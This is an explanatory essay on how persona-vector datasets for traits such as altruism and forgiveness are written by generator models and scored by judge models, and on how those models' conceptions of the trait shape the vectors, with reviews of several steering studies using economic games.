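# Whose idea of altruism? Values inherited from the model that writes a trait dataset

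## How a language model comes to define a trait

Language models vary in traits such as politeness, sycophancy and altruism. Researchers measure these traits and sometimes try to strengthen or weaken them. To do either, they need a *trait dataset*, which contains situations where the trait could appear, answers that show it, answers that do not, and a rubric of written criteria for scoring answers. A language model, called the *generator*, now often writes most of the dataset. A *judge* model scores the answers, and the *target* is the model whose behaviour the researchers want to measure or change.

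Having a language model define a trait saves a lot of work, but it also settles, usually without discussion, a question on which people disagree. Suppose an uncle pays for his nephew's schooling and gives nothing to famine relief. Some people would call him altruistic and others merely loyal, but scoring him with a rubric requires a single number. If a model wrote the rubric, that number may depend on an idea of altruism that no researcher chose.

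### From a sentence to a vector

The usual method comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) that corresponds to a trait. Later teams have copied the method closely. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes the full template, so the steps are easy to follow.

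The process starts with the trait's name and a short description. For altruism, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used one sentence about benefiting others, often at a cost, without expecting anything back. The template hands name and description to the generator and asks for three things in a single reply:

- five pairs of instructions, one of each pair commanding the target to show the trait and the other commanding the opposite behaviour;
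- forty questions that might bring the trait out without openly asking for it;
- a rubric, with a blank in which the generator must describe the trait in its own words.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gives a worked example for empathy. The generator, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote one instruction that calls for deep understanding and compassion, and an opposing instruction that calls for "detachment, focusing only on facts and dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". One of the forty questions concerns a close friend who has unexpectedly lost a job. The target, a small Llama model, answered every question under every instruction, producing 400 answers. GPT-4.1-mini, a judge from a different company, then rated each answer from 0 (no empathy) to 100. The team kept answers to pro-empathy instructions only if they scored above 50, and answers to anti-empathy instructions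 only if they scored below 50.

What remains is two piles of text. For each answer the researchers record the target's average activation *h*, and the persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two piles:

*v* = mean(*h* over answers that show the trait) − mean(*h* over answers that do not)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations while it writes, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α should strengthen the trait, and a negative α should weaken it. The arithmetic includes no definition of empathy, so the vector represents whatever differs between the piles.

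The details vary by team. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of marking and answering in education, uses twenty questions for each of seven traits and keeps an answer only if the judge scores it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) holds back half of the forty questions to check the finished vectors.

The method takes little effort, and Lu and colleagues applied it to 240 traits, from *acerbic* to *methodical*. They drew up the list and its short descriptions by going back and forth with Claude Sonnet 4. They kept a trait if at least ten pairs of opposed answers differed by 50 points or more on the judge's scale. Five instruction pairs and a shared pool of 240 questions yield 1,200 matched pairs per trait, so this low threshold required fewer than one in a hundred to differ that much. Their later analysis has 240 components for two of the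 target models and 239 for the third, which suggests that the rule removed at most one trait.

A stricter threshold would still test only whether the target's responses differ between the two instructions. If a generator defined *generous* as lavish with praise, the target would praise heavily under one instruction and sparingly under the other, the judge would give the two sets of responses very different scores, and the trait would pass.

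### One concept, several conceptions

The political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception fits the problem well. The *concept* of justice is the role that principles of justice play in assigning rights and duties and settling how a society divides its advantages. A *conception* of justice, in Rawls's words, "is an interpretation of this role" (quoted in the Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Concept of & Conception of*). Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates the distinction with the word "good". If one person holds that the good is human flourishing and another that it is pleasure, they share a concept and dispute its content. The philosopher W. B. Gallie went further and held that people will never agree on the criteria for some concepts, which he called essentially contested.

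Social scientists have a procedure for defining contested concepts before measuring them. The framework in *Position* (2025) separates a *background concept*, the broad cluster of meanings a word has, from a *systematized concept*, the specific formulation a study adopts. Researchers build an instrument only after they have settled on the systematized concept. This separation lets people with different perspectives argue about the formulation before they argue about the instrument. In the process described above, the whole step from background to systematized concept takes one sentence, and part of it happens in the generator's reply.

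Altruism has at least four conceptions in wide use, and they part company most visibly over reciprocity.

On one account, an act is altruistic if it helps someone else and leaves the person who does it worse off, whatever that person was thinking. Biologists use a strict version and measure the loss in survival and reproduction. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism*, note that future reciprocity cannot explain the extreme case, in which an organism gives up reproducing. Ordinary reciprocity doesn't count as altruism on this account, because a favour that earns an equal return leaves the person who did it no worse off. The account is attractive because an observer can check whether an act meets the definition. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, object that it does not match how people use the word.

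**Unselfish motive.** On this definition, an act is altruistic if the agent does it for the other person's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who slows down where children are playing because she cares about not hurting them. The act need not involve sacrifice. Someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who phones the box office so that another person can have it loses nothing, but the encyclopedia still counts this as pure altruism. Reciprocity is a matter of degree on this view, because an act can be altruistic even when some of its motives are self-interested. *Altruism, Ethical*, a reference article, places reciprocal altruism somewhere between self-interest and pure altruism. An essay on DailyGood, however, says that if the helper expects the favour back, most people will not consider it altruism at all.

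Schefczyk and Peacock prefer the motive account of altruism to the behavioural one but think both are incomplete. They treat altruism as a "thick" concept, one that evaluates as well as describes. If they are right, a judge that scores altruism is also scoring merit.

**Impartial concern for strangers.** Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, reports a standard objection to egoism: no fact about oneself justifies leaving other people out of one's ultimate ends. Many utilitarians apply the same reasoning to the people close to them. If I am not special, neither is my neighbour, so someone far away with a greater need has a stronger claim to my help. On this view, a past favour is no reason to help someone, and a habit of helping those who can repay looks like bias.

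**Duty to kin and partners.** On the remaining account, an altruistic person looks after family, friends and allies. Evolutionary explanations of helping, such as those EncycloReader lists, give a central place to kinship, shared interests with one's group and direct reciprocity. They explain why such help might spread, but the idea that anyone *owes* it is a separate, moral claim. People who accept that claim see returning favours as part of altruism, and think someone who sends his savings to strangers abroad while his brother sinks into debt has failed at it.

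These accounts agree on many cases. Most would count wading into a river to save a drowning stranger as altruistic. But suppose a dataset includes a question about whether to lend money to a cousin who lent you some last year, or give the same sum to famine relief as you had planned. The cost account favours neither option. On the motive account, the answer depends on why you choose as you do. Impartial concern favours the relief fund, while duty to kin and partners favours the cousin, who is a relative and has helped you before. The rubric has to rank the answers even though the accounts disagree.

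### Two games with money

Economists often study altruism by observing what people do with money rather than by defining it. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, yet most give something, so experimenters commonly treat the gift as a measure of altruism. But some dictators may give to avoid looking greedy. In one experiment that hid their choices even from the experimenter, more of them kept everything.

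In the *ultimatum game*, unlike the dictator game, the second player can refuse the division the first proposes, and then both get nothing. Offers average about 40 per cent of the sum, and players often refuse less than 30 per cent, though play varies widely between societies. An offer of half can come from generosity, a norm of fairness or fear of refusal, so the game is a poorer test of altruism than the dictator game, but a better test of what people will tolerate.

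Both games also reflect a particular conception of altruism. In the standard version, the recipient is an anonymous stranger and the players never meet again. This design suits the costly-benefit account, and it suits impartial concern fairly well. It almost entirely excludes duties to kin and partners, because the recipient is neither.

### Four ways in

The person who writes a trait's description can bring their own conception of the trait into the dataset. Feng and colleagues define the self-interested pole of agreeableness, one of the five broad dimensions of personality in psychology, as competitive, sceptical and direct, with a preference for personal goals and for independence over conformity. Plenty of generous people are sceptical and direct. A vector built on this description will link bluntness with selfishness to some degree, so anyone who uses it to steer a model away from selfishness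 may also get a more agreeable tone. Readers can at least see the definition and object to it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, make this somewhat easier by tying each of their 53 traits to published work in psychology, education or AI.

Sometimes the person supplies only a word for the trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which reuses the list of 240 traits, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the one-sentence description as well as the instructions and the rubric. The model is told to describe how the trait applies to an assistant's communication style. That wording is harmless for *playful* or *poetic*, but a moral trait would be defined by how the assistant talks to people rather than how it treats them.

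Even with a careful description of the trait, the generator determines what counts as its opposite and who needs help in the questions. The opposite of empathy could be cruelty, indifference or inattention. In the example from Karny and colleagues it was a cool attention to facts, so their vector partly contrasts warmth with factuality. Concern for an unemployed close friend also differs in kind from concern for an unemployed stranger, so forty questions about friends would build a circle of concern into the dataset even if the rubric didn't specify one.

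A judge model's scores then determine which answers are kept as examples of the trait. The judge follows a rubric, but a line such as "0 (trait not present at all) to 100 (trait strongly present)" doesn't specify how to score hard cases, so those scores depend on the judge's own understanding of the trait. Karny and colleagues used a judge from a different provider so that the generator's answers would not be scored by a model from the same family. This protects against favouritism, but not if both companies' models share an idea of the trait. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, one of their two target models, as the judge for both. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on a third model's answers for just three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) and found similar curves.

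The target model also helps define the trait, because it writes the answers from which the vector is computed. When told to be generous, it does what *it* associates with generosity. Lu and colleagues found *generous* among the five traits closest to the default assistant in two of their three target models. In the third, Gemma 2 27B, *generous* is grouped with *curious*, *exploratory* and *proactive* at one end of an axis, with *concise*, *efficient* and *literal* at the other. Chatbots therefore seem to associate generosity partly with saying more.

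The same method can therefore give different results in different target models. Zeng and colleagues sorted traits by whether a model shows them unprompted, shows them only when steered, or resists the procedure. Of 19 general personality traits, Qwen3-8B showed 3 unprompted and 16 only when steered. The model gpt-oss-20b showed 7 unprompted and 7 only when steered, and it resisted the procedure for 4 others. The last trait, evil, got no score because the model refused to write any evil examples, which left one of the two sets of examples empty.

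Selfishness can also be hard to induce. When Feng and colleagues steered a model strongly towards carelessness, the judge's score rose from 2.8 to 96.2, but steering equally strongly towards self-interest raised it only from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute the smaller rise to safety training. Yet on another benchmark, with Llama-3-8B as the target and the pole relabelled *antagonistic*, their method averaged 4.75 out of 5. The two tests used different targets, judges and scoring prompts, so the resistance may be specific to one model or to one way of asking.

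A target model forms some of its associations with a trait very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from successive pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these early directions still steered the finished assistant. Humour was the exception and had barely emerged by the end. The team studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, so the finding may not carry over to altruism. If it does, the target's share of the definition comes largely from its pretraining text. The team also found that different ways of prompting for the same trait all gave working vectors, but each brought out a different facet of the trait.

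## An altruism measure built from fifty model-written dilemmas

Sun and Zhang tested whether a persona vector could change what a language model does with money as well as how it talks. They built vectors for altruism and forgiveness and used them to steer Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in a series of economic games. The paper includes the altruism dataset's trait description and all ten instructions in full, so readers can examine them.

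Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote fifty moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering time. Five instructions call for altruistic answers and five for the opposite. Applying all ten to every dilemma yields 250 answers of each kind. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed altruism.

| Part of the dataset | Who produced it |
|---|---|
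| One-sentence description of altruism | Apparently Sun and Zhang, who call their traits "hand-crafted" |
| Fifty dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ten instructions | The paper does not say |
| Answers | Qwen 2.5-7B |
| Scores | GPT-4.1-mini |

The instructions determine what counts as the opposite of altruism, but the paper does not say who wrote them. Claude may well have, since Sun and Zhang say language models generated their contrasting data, and in the usual template the model that writes the questions also writes the instructions. The paper also omits the prompt that the judge used to score altruism, although it includes the coherence prompt and links to a public repository of code and prompts.

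### What the filter keeps

Sun and Zhang compute the vector from average activations, as in the standard method, but they match each altruistic answer with a non-altruistic one and average the differences:

*x* = (1/|*S*|) Σ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ), summing over the pairs *i* in *S*

Here *P*ᵢ is the average activation for the altruistic answer in pair *i*, and *N*ᵢ is the average activation for the non-altruistic one. *S* is the set of pairs that pass a filter, and |*S*| is the number of pairs in it. The result, *x*, is the persona vector for one of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. Sun and Zhang settled on layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret. Steering follows the usual rule, with β as the multiplier:

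*ã* = *a* + β*x*

where *a* is the layer-20 activation while Qwen writes and *ã* is the altered activation that replaces it.

The filter keeps a pair only if the judge scores the altruistic answer at least 50 and the selfish answer below 50. It would drop a hypothetical pair scored 60 and 55, because the supposedly selfish answer looks too altruistic. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the filter would keep a pair scored 51 and 49 but drop one scored 49 and 5. Every pair that stays has equal weight in the average.

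This filtering lets the judge's notion of altruism affect what the vector represents. Suppose a colleague who once covered your shift asks you to cover hers, and Qwen, instructed to favour fair exchange, advises you to agree because she did the same for you. A judge that rates returning a favour as fairly altruistic might score this answer 55, which removes the pair. A judge that counts help as altruistic only if the helper gets nothing in return might score it 35, which keeps the pair. The difference between unconditional help and a returned favour then becomes part of the "altruism" direction.

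How much this matters depends on how many such pairs survive. Two of the five negative instructions explicitly concern getting something back. If every pair passed the filter, those two would supply 100 of the 250 pairs, or 40 per cent. If a lenient judge removed half of them and nothing else, their share would fall to 50 of 200, or 25 per cent. Sun and Zhang don't report how many pairs the filter kept, so readers can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

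### Fair exchange at the selfish pole

Under the description of altruism, the helper must act "without expecting something in return". The instructions take this further. One positive instruction is to stress giving "without expectation of reciprocity or reward". Its negative counterpart is to frame answers around "the importance of reciprocity and fair exchange", with the added advice that people should help when they have something to gain or when both sides benefit. Another negative instruction is to favour helping only when it requires little sacrifice or when you expect something back. The remaining three negative instructions appeal more plainly to self-interest, such as maximising personal advantage and avoiding unnecessary burdens.

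The measure therefore places mutual aid at the same pole as selfishness. It groups farmers who take turns bringing in one another's harvests with a neighbour who never helps anyone. It would also place much of the ordinary giving in parts of New Guinea at that pole, because accepting a gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people would agree with part of this. In *Good deeds gone bad* (2018), Carlson and Zaki asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to judge good deeds such as giving blood. In their second study, 406 participants used a scale from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic). Deeds done *in order to* get a material benefit, such as a gift card, averaged −0.96, lower than the 0.32 that other participants gave to neutral acts such as going to the cinema. When the same sort of benefit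 was only a side effect, the average was 2.66, not far below the 3.25 for deeds that benefited only other people.

These raters would probably agree that someone who helps only for gain is selfish, but they would be less likely to agree that mutually beneficial help is selfish when the benefit was not the motive. A gift card for giving blood is closer to a payment than to a returned favour, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who help each other over many years.

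The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism draws distinctions that are missing from the negative instructions. Suppose A was kind to B when B was a child, and years later B helps A out of trouble. If B cares about A and isn't merely paying off a debt, the entry counts the help as altruistic, even though B chose A over a stranger because of their shared past. Returning a borrowed book on time is moral behaviour but not altruism, because the borrower's motive is to keep a promise, though it is hardly selfish either. An instruction to stress "reciprocity and fair exchange" could elicit answers of both kinds, along with answers that really are about personal gain, and all of them would go into the vector as the opposite of altruism.

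The entry also distinguishes a strong sense of altruism, in which the agent expects to lose something, from a weak sense, in which the motive is at least partly a wish to benefit someone. Sun and Zhang's description allows for the weak sense, since it says only that costs "often" accompany altruism. But four of the five positive instructions mention sacrifice, cost, effort or burden, so the dataset is closer to the strong sense than its description is.

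None of the ten instructions mentions relatives, friends, community or obligation; the people who receive help are just "others". *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a review of cross-cultural research, reports that Americans tend to treat interpersonal morality as a matter of personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with a role. A woman might take in her husband's elderly mother because she believes a daughter-in-law should. Neither set of instructions fits her, because she isn't looking for an advantage and wouldn't describe what she does as a sacrifice beyond her duty.

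The forgiveness dataset has the same peculiarity. Its description contrasts forgiveness with holding grudges and permanently punishing people, but its negative instructions recommend accountability, appropriate boundaries and "healthy skepticism". Another vector represents the expectation that *other people* will be altruistic, and one of its negative instructions calls for "realistic or pessimistic expectations". Many people would defend fair exchange, accountability and realism as virtues, so a vector that points away from them may point away from some virtues as well as from vice.

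### From $15 to $55

Sun and Zhang tested the altruism vector in six games. Besides the dictator and ultimatum games, they used four others:

- a trust game, in which the model sends some of its $100 to another player, the sum triples, and the other player decides how much to return;
- an overfishing game, in which two players take fish from a shared lake and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 between them;
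- a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect;
- an apology game, in which the model has already caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.

The dictator game best fits the dataset's description of altruism, because the recipient can't give anything back. The trust game fits it badly, because a player who sends a large sum may be hoping to make money, and the description excludes giving in the hope of a return. In the apology game, the model arguably owes the payments it makes.

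In the dictator game, Qwen gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. Offers in the ultimatum and apology games rose too. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the amounts from the answers, but anyone can check them, so these results don't depend on the judge's criteria for altruism. A player who wanted to be fair would stop at an equal split of $50, so giving more suggests that the vector steers the model towards self-sacrifice.

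Negative steering worked much less well. Giving fell slightly as β went down to −2, but below that the model raised its offers in both the dictator and the ultimatum game. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions in the model, so steering away from altruism is not the same as steering towards selfishness. They found a hint of this without steering too, since Qwen's answers with no instruction resembled its answers under selfish instructions in both the judge's ratings and the model's activations. They acknowledge that this could also mean Qwen is self-interested by default.

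Sun and Zhang report that, in the low-altruism answers, the model reasons about maximising its payoff and concludes that it should keep as much as possible. This counts against another possible explanation, which is that the negative pole contains fair exchange as well as selfishness, so pushing the model towards it might sometimes produce a fair split.

Incoherence may best explain the odd rise in offers, which begins only below β = −2. At large values of β, positive or negative, Qwen's answers become less coherent. Its reasons stop matching its choices, and it occasionally switches between English and Chinese. For this reason, Sun and Zhang focus most of their analysis on values between −3 and 3. Qwen gives only $15 to begin with, so it has little room to give less, and incoherent answers are likely to raise the average. Random offers between $0 and $100 would average $50.

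### One judge, several jobs

GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers that go into the vector, rates the steered model's answers for altruism, and extracts that model's decisions. Extracting decisions is clerical, but the other two jobs together create a risk of circularity. Sun and Zhang acknowledge in their discussion that using the same model as trait rater and game judge could introduce "circularity and shared biases", and they suggest human raters or other automated judges as a remedy.

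For example, if the judge mistakes a warm tone for altruism, its scores will favour pairs in which the altruistic answer is warm and the other is cold, so the vector will partly represent warmth. Steering with the vector will then make Qwen's answers warmer, and the judge's altruism ratings will rise as hoped without revealing the mistake.

Sun and Zhang's first test has a similar weakness. They collected 50 answers per game under each of eleven conditions: five altruistic instructions, five selfish ones and no instruction. Altruistic instructions raised both the judge's ratings and the *projection*, a measure of how far the model's activations extend along the persona vector, computed as the inner product ⟨*a*, *x*⟩. But the ten instructions appear to be the same ones they used to build the vector, and the ratings come from the judge that selected the vector's pairs. Agreement between the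 two measures shows that the vector carries over from dilemmas to games, but it can't show that either of them measures altruism.

Zeng and colleagues note that the original persona vectors paper validated this judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had two people compare pairs of answers for evil. One person agreed with the model on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. However, each pair contained one answer that the model had scored below 20 and another that it had scored above 70, and people and models should agree on cases that clear. The result may not carry over to Sun and Zhang's filter, because the filter cuts at 50, where the doubtful cases lie, and because altruism is a different trait from evil.

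A second check by Moskvoretskii and colleagues is more informative about doubtful cases. It tested GPT-4.1, a larger relative of the judge, on the four "roots of evil" described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister. The model matched human annotators perfectly on sadism but missed more cases of idealism, in which people do harm for a cause they believe in. Help that expects a return may be similarly hard for a judge of altruism to classify, since it has some features of the trait but lacks others.

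In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested altruism in 24 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, with a self-assessment questionnaire and 17 forced choices between a self-interested and an altruistic option. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5 per cent altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini had one of the widest gaps, rating itself 89 per cent altruistic but choosing the altruistic option 65 per cent of the time.

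GPT-4.1-mini evidently endorses altruistic statements more readily than altruistic choices, so as a judge it could easily give too much credit to answers that only sound altruistic. This doesn't prove that it judges other models' answers poorly, because rating yourself and rating someone else are different tasks, and in Andric's choices the models were advising a friend, so they gave up nothing themselves. Andric also acknowledges that the scenarios reflect conceptions of altruism from WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

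### Sounding generous

In Sun and Zhang's games, the judge's ratings and the model's choices often diverged. As β went from 0 to 5 in the apology game, altruism ratings tripled, while the amount Qwen paid rose by only half. However, ratings and dollars are different scales, so these increases are not directly comparable. Qwen could pay at most $100, so if it already paid more than about $33 without steering, its payments could not have tripled. A β of 5 is also well into the range where coherence suffers.

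The forgiveness results are harder to dismiss. Sun and Zhang tested the forgiveness vector in eight scenarios, keeping β between −3 and 3. Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but the model's choices became *less* forgiving in the trust games, the partner-choice game and a game of costly punishment.

In the trust scenarios, the other player had kept everything in an earlier round. At high β, Qwen sent around $30 as a cautious first step, and its answers mentioned "rebuilding confidence". Without steering, its answers tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. Sun and Zhang treat the smaller transfer as less forgiving, but the judge rated the cautious answers as highly forgiving.

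The judge's view is defensible. Someone can forgive a friend who never repaid a loan and still lend him less next time. On this view, forgiveness means giving up resentment, and trust has to be earned again. Sun and Zhang instead measure forgiveness in dollars sent, which assumes that forgiving someone means trusting them as before. Their description of the trait includes both giving second chances and being willing to restore trust, so it doesn't settle which meaning applies.

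The partner-choice game is an even more doubtful measure. The model must choose between a player who returned a fair share in eight of ten past games and one who did so in only two. All those games were with other people. Choosing the more reliable partner looks like common sense, and the model seems to have nothing to forgive because neither player has wronged it.

In costly punishment, by contrast, the other player has taken $15 more than an equal share from a common pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Punishing plainly means not letting the offence go. If steering makes the model more willing to punish while its forgiveness rating goes up, a dispute over what forgiveness means can't explain the result, and the judge is rewarding the way the model talks.

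The wording of the trait descriptions may partly explain this, since both begin with "Responses that emphasize". Read literally, they define altruism and forgiveness by what a response emphasizes. A response that dwells on kindness and gives $20 could fit that definition better than one that gives $60 without comment. If the judge's scoring prompt uses the same wording, the judge is following its rubric when it prefers the kind-sounding response.

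In Sun and Zhang's word counts for the dictator game, "utility" fell from 1.5 appearances per answer at β = −3 to 0.02 at β = 3, while "kind" rose from none to 1.1. In the apology game, "payoff" fell from 2.5 appearances per answer to 0.06. The vector therefore contrasts the vocabulary of kindness with that of economics. Some of this change is what one would expect of a more altruistic speaker, but a model can also change its vocabulary without giving more money.

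This is a general hazard of building vectors from contrasting texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the two sets of texts often differ in length, syntax, format and framing, not only in the intended concept. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering changes features of a text that it was not meant to change. They steered three models on eleven behaviours, including wealth-seeking and willingness to use force, and had another model score fifteen features of the writing, such as formality, emotional tone and use of evidence. Of 495 statistical tests, 424 showed a significant shift. The behaviours did not include altruism, and a statistically significant shift can be small, but the pattern fits what Sun and Zhang saw.

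Adarsh and colleagues also tried to undo these side effects by building a second vector for a feature such as formality or evaluative language, then adding or subtracting it while steering. This reversed about 78 per cent of the unwanted changes, and in about 93 per cent of cases the model still preferred the same option as before. The same technique could help to separate generous language from generous behaviour. If removing the shift in evaluative language from Sun and Zhang's steered answers made the altruism ratings collapse but the payments did not fall, the judge would have been scoring mostly style. Using human raters and dilemmas written by a different model would test the dataset more broadly.

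Another remedy is to have the rubric score the model's choices. A rubric for the costly-punishment game could record only whether the model punishes, so talking about second chances wouldn't raise its score. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by starting from a contrast in how much money a model gives away. Whoever writes such a rubric still has to decide which choices count, such as whether sending $30 in the trust game to someone who cheated you last time is forgiveness.

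## Altruism defined by giving in the dictator game

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from Sun's co-author) define altruism by how much a model gives away in the dictator game. They ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to divide $100 between itself and another player and to reply only with the amount it gives. The method needs no model-written dilemmas, rubric or judge, and because the reply is only a number, kind wording can't be mistaken for generosity.

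### A one-word contrast

Zhang and colleagues contrast two instructions that differ by one word, telling Llama that it is either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. A single adjective leaves less room for unintended additions than Sun and Zhang's full sentences did, though the model still has to interpret it.

Zhang and colleagues calculate Llama's giving from the probabilities of its possible replies, rather than by collecting replies and averaging them. They take the ten continuations Llama is most likely to write next, discard any that aren't valid amounts, and average the rest, weighted by probability. If Llama were 90 per cent likely to write 50 and 10 per cent likely to write 10, its giving would count as $46.

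Llama gave 46.4 per cent of the money when the prompt didn't tell it to be generous or selfish, 49.1 per cent when told to be generous and 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. Zhang and colleagues cite Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than 41,000 individual games, in which people gave about 28 per cent on average. By that standard Llama is unusually generous, and even when told to be selfish it gives only about six percentage points less than the human average. But few people give the average amount. In Engel's data 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

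The two adjectives also have very unequal effects. "Generous" raised Llama's giving by 2.7 points from its ordinary level, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. The drop therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the contrast, and a vector built from that contrast will mostly represent *not being selfish*.

### From one word to 2,048 features

Zhang and colleagues use *sparse autoencoders* to find out what the adjective changes inside the model. A language model represents many concepts in the same activations, so a single number in them rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

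In each of Llama's 32 layers, the team subtracted the activation under "selfish" from the activation under "generous" and measured how far the difference extends along each feature's direction:

*A*ᵢ = (*h*(generous) − *h*(selfish)) · *d*ᵢ

*d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and a large *A*ᵢ, positive or negative, means that the feature accounts for much of the difference. Some features might respond only to a particular wording, so the team repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts. These changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced the adjectives with "prosocial" or "egoistic", or rephrased the task. The team kept a feature only if it ranked among the thousand strongest in its layer for all nine pairs and always had the same sign. They then selected the top 2,048 of these features, or 0.024 per cent of the dictionary.

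To test whether these features cause the change in giving or merely accompany it, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the generous prompt but overwrote the chosen features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Giving fell from 49.1 to 30.5 per cent, about two thirds of the way to the selfish level. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt. Features more active in step-by-step reasoning had most of the effect. Patching them alone lowered giving by 10.3 points, compared with 1.0 for features more active in quick, associative judgments.

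The steering vector adds up the changes in 655 of these features:

*f* = Σ Δ*f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where Δ*f*ᵢ is how much more active feature *i* is under "generous" than under "selfish". The team then steered Llama in the usual way, with α as the multiplier. Under the neutral prompt, a positive α concentrated its answers on half the money, and a negative α moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in games that had played no part in building it. In the trust game, Llama sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent at α = 1 and 2.8 per cent at α = −1.

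Interpretations of individual features are less certain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that about 70 per cent of features differ when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same model and data from a different random start. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur carry most of the useful signal and that the others matter little individually. The patching and steering results depend on the combined effect of hundreds of features, so they are more reliable than the label on any one feature.

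### Half as the ceiling

This design also reflects a conception of altruism. The steered Llama gives at most half the money, whereas the vector Sun and Zhang built from dilemmas pushed Qwen's average gift above half. If altruism is measured by its cost to the giver, giving $100 is more altruistic than giving $50. Impartial concern can favour stopping at $50, because the stranger matters as much as the giver but no more. Zhang and colleagues supplied the word "generous" without choosing between these accounts. Llama responded by giving about half, and the vector inherited that response.

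The team's feature labels also have no category for giving away more than half. For each feature, the team compared the ten words it makes Llama most likely to write with hand-made lists. "Split", "half", "equal" and "50" count as fairness, while "zero", "keep", "nothing", "all" and "everything" count as self-interest. A feature that prompted Llama to hand over everything could therefore be labelled as self-interest. The team used the lists only to describe features it had already selected, so the lists didn't create the ceiling, though they could hide exceptions to it.

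Giving changed substantially when Zhang and colleagues patched the features linked to strategy words, but hardly changed when they patched those linked to emotional words such as "sorry" and "glad". This suggests that how warm a model sounds is a poor guide to how much it gives. But the comparison is uneven, because Llama has to answer with a number and the strategy words include 0, 40, 50 and 60, so some of the features linked to them directly promote possible answers.

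Steering also raised the smallest offer Llama would accept as the second player in the ultimatum game, which is odd for an altruist. Refusing $20 out of $100 costs the responder $20 and the other player $80, so someone who cared only about the other player's welfare would accept any offer, while someone who cared about fairness might well refuse. The vector seems to represent a preference for equal shares, which makes Llama give more when it holds the money and demand more when the other player does.

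*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same behaviour the opposite way. Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on the choices of Llama-3.3-70B as the responder. They labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and refused offers "low altruism". By that standard, Zhang and colleagues' "generous" direction makes a responder *less* altruistic. But a player who wants only money will also accept every offer above zero, so acceptance alone doesn't show altruism. Both teams avoided written criteria for altruism, but each still had to decide which choices counted as altruistic.

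Even with agreed labels, one type of choice may not predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to elicitation questions and used the estimates to predict the final round of several games. In every game, every model ended up with more for itself than predicted. Defining a trait by the elicitation answers would have made all the models look less self-interested than they were in the games.

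### Why one model gives 46 per cent and another 15

Before any steering, Llama gave about three times as much as Qwen. The two studies also differ in almost everything else, so this gap doesn't show that Llama is the more altruistic model.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen 2.5-7B |
| Default giving | 46.4% | 15% |
| Under positive steering | Concentrates on half | Up to 55% |
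| Reply requested | A whole number only | A decision and a brief justification |
| How giving was calculated | From the probabilities of possible answers | From amounts extracted from written answers |

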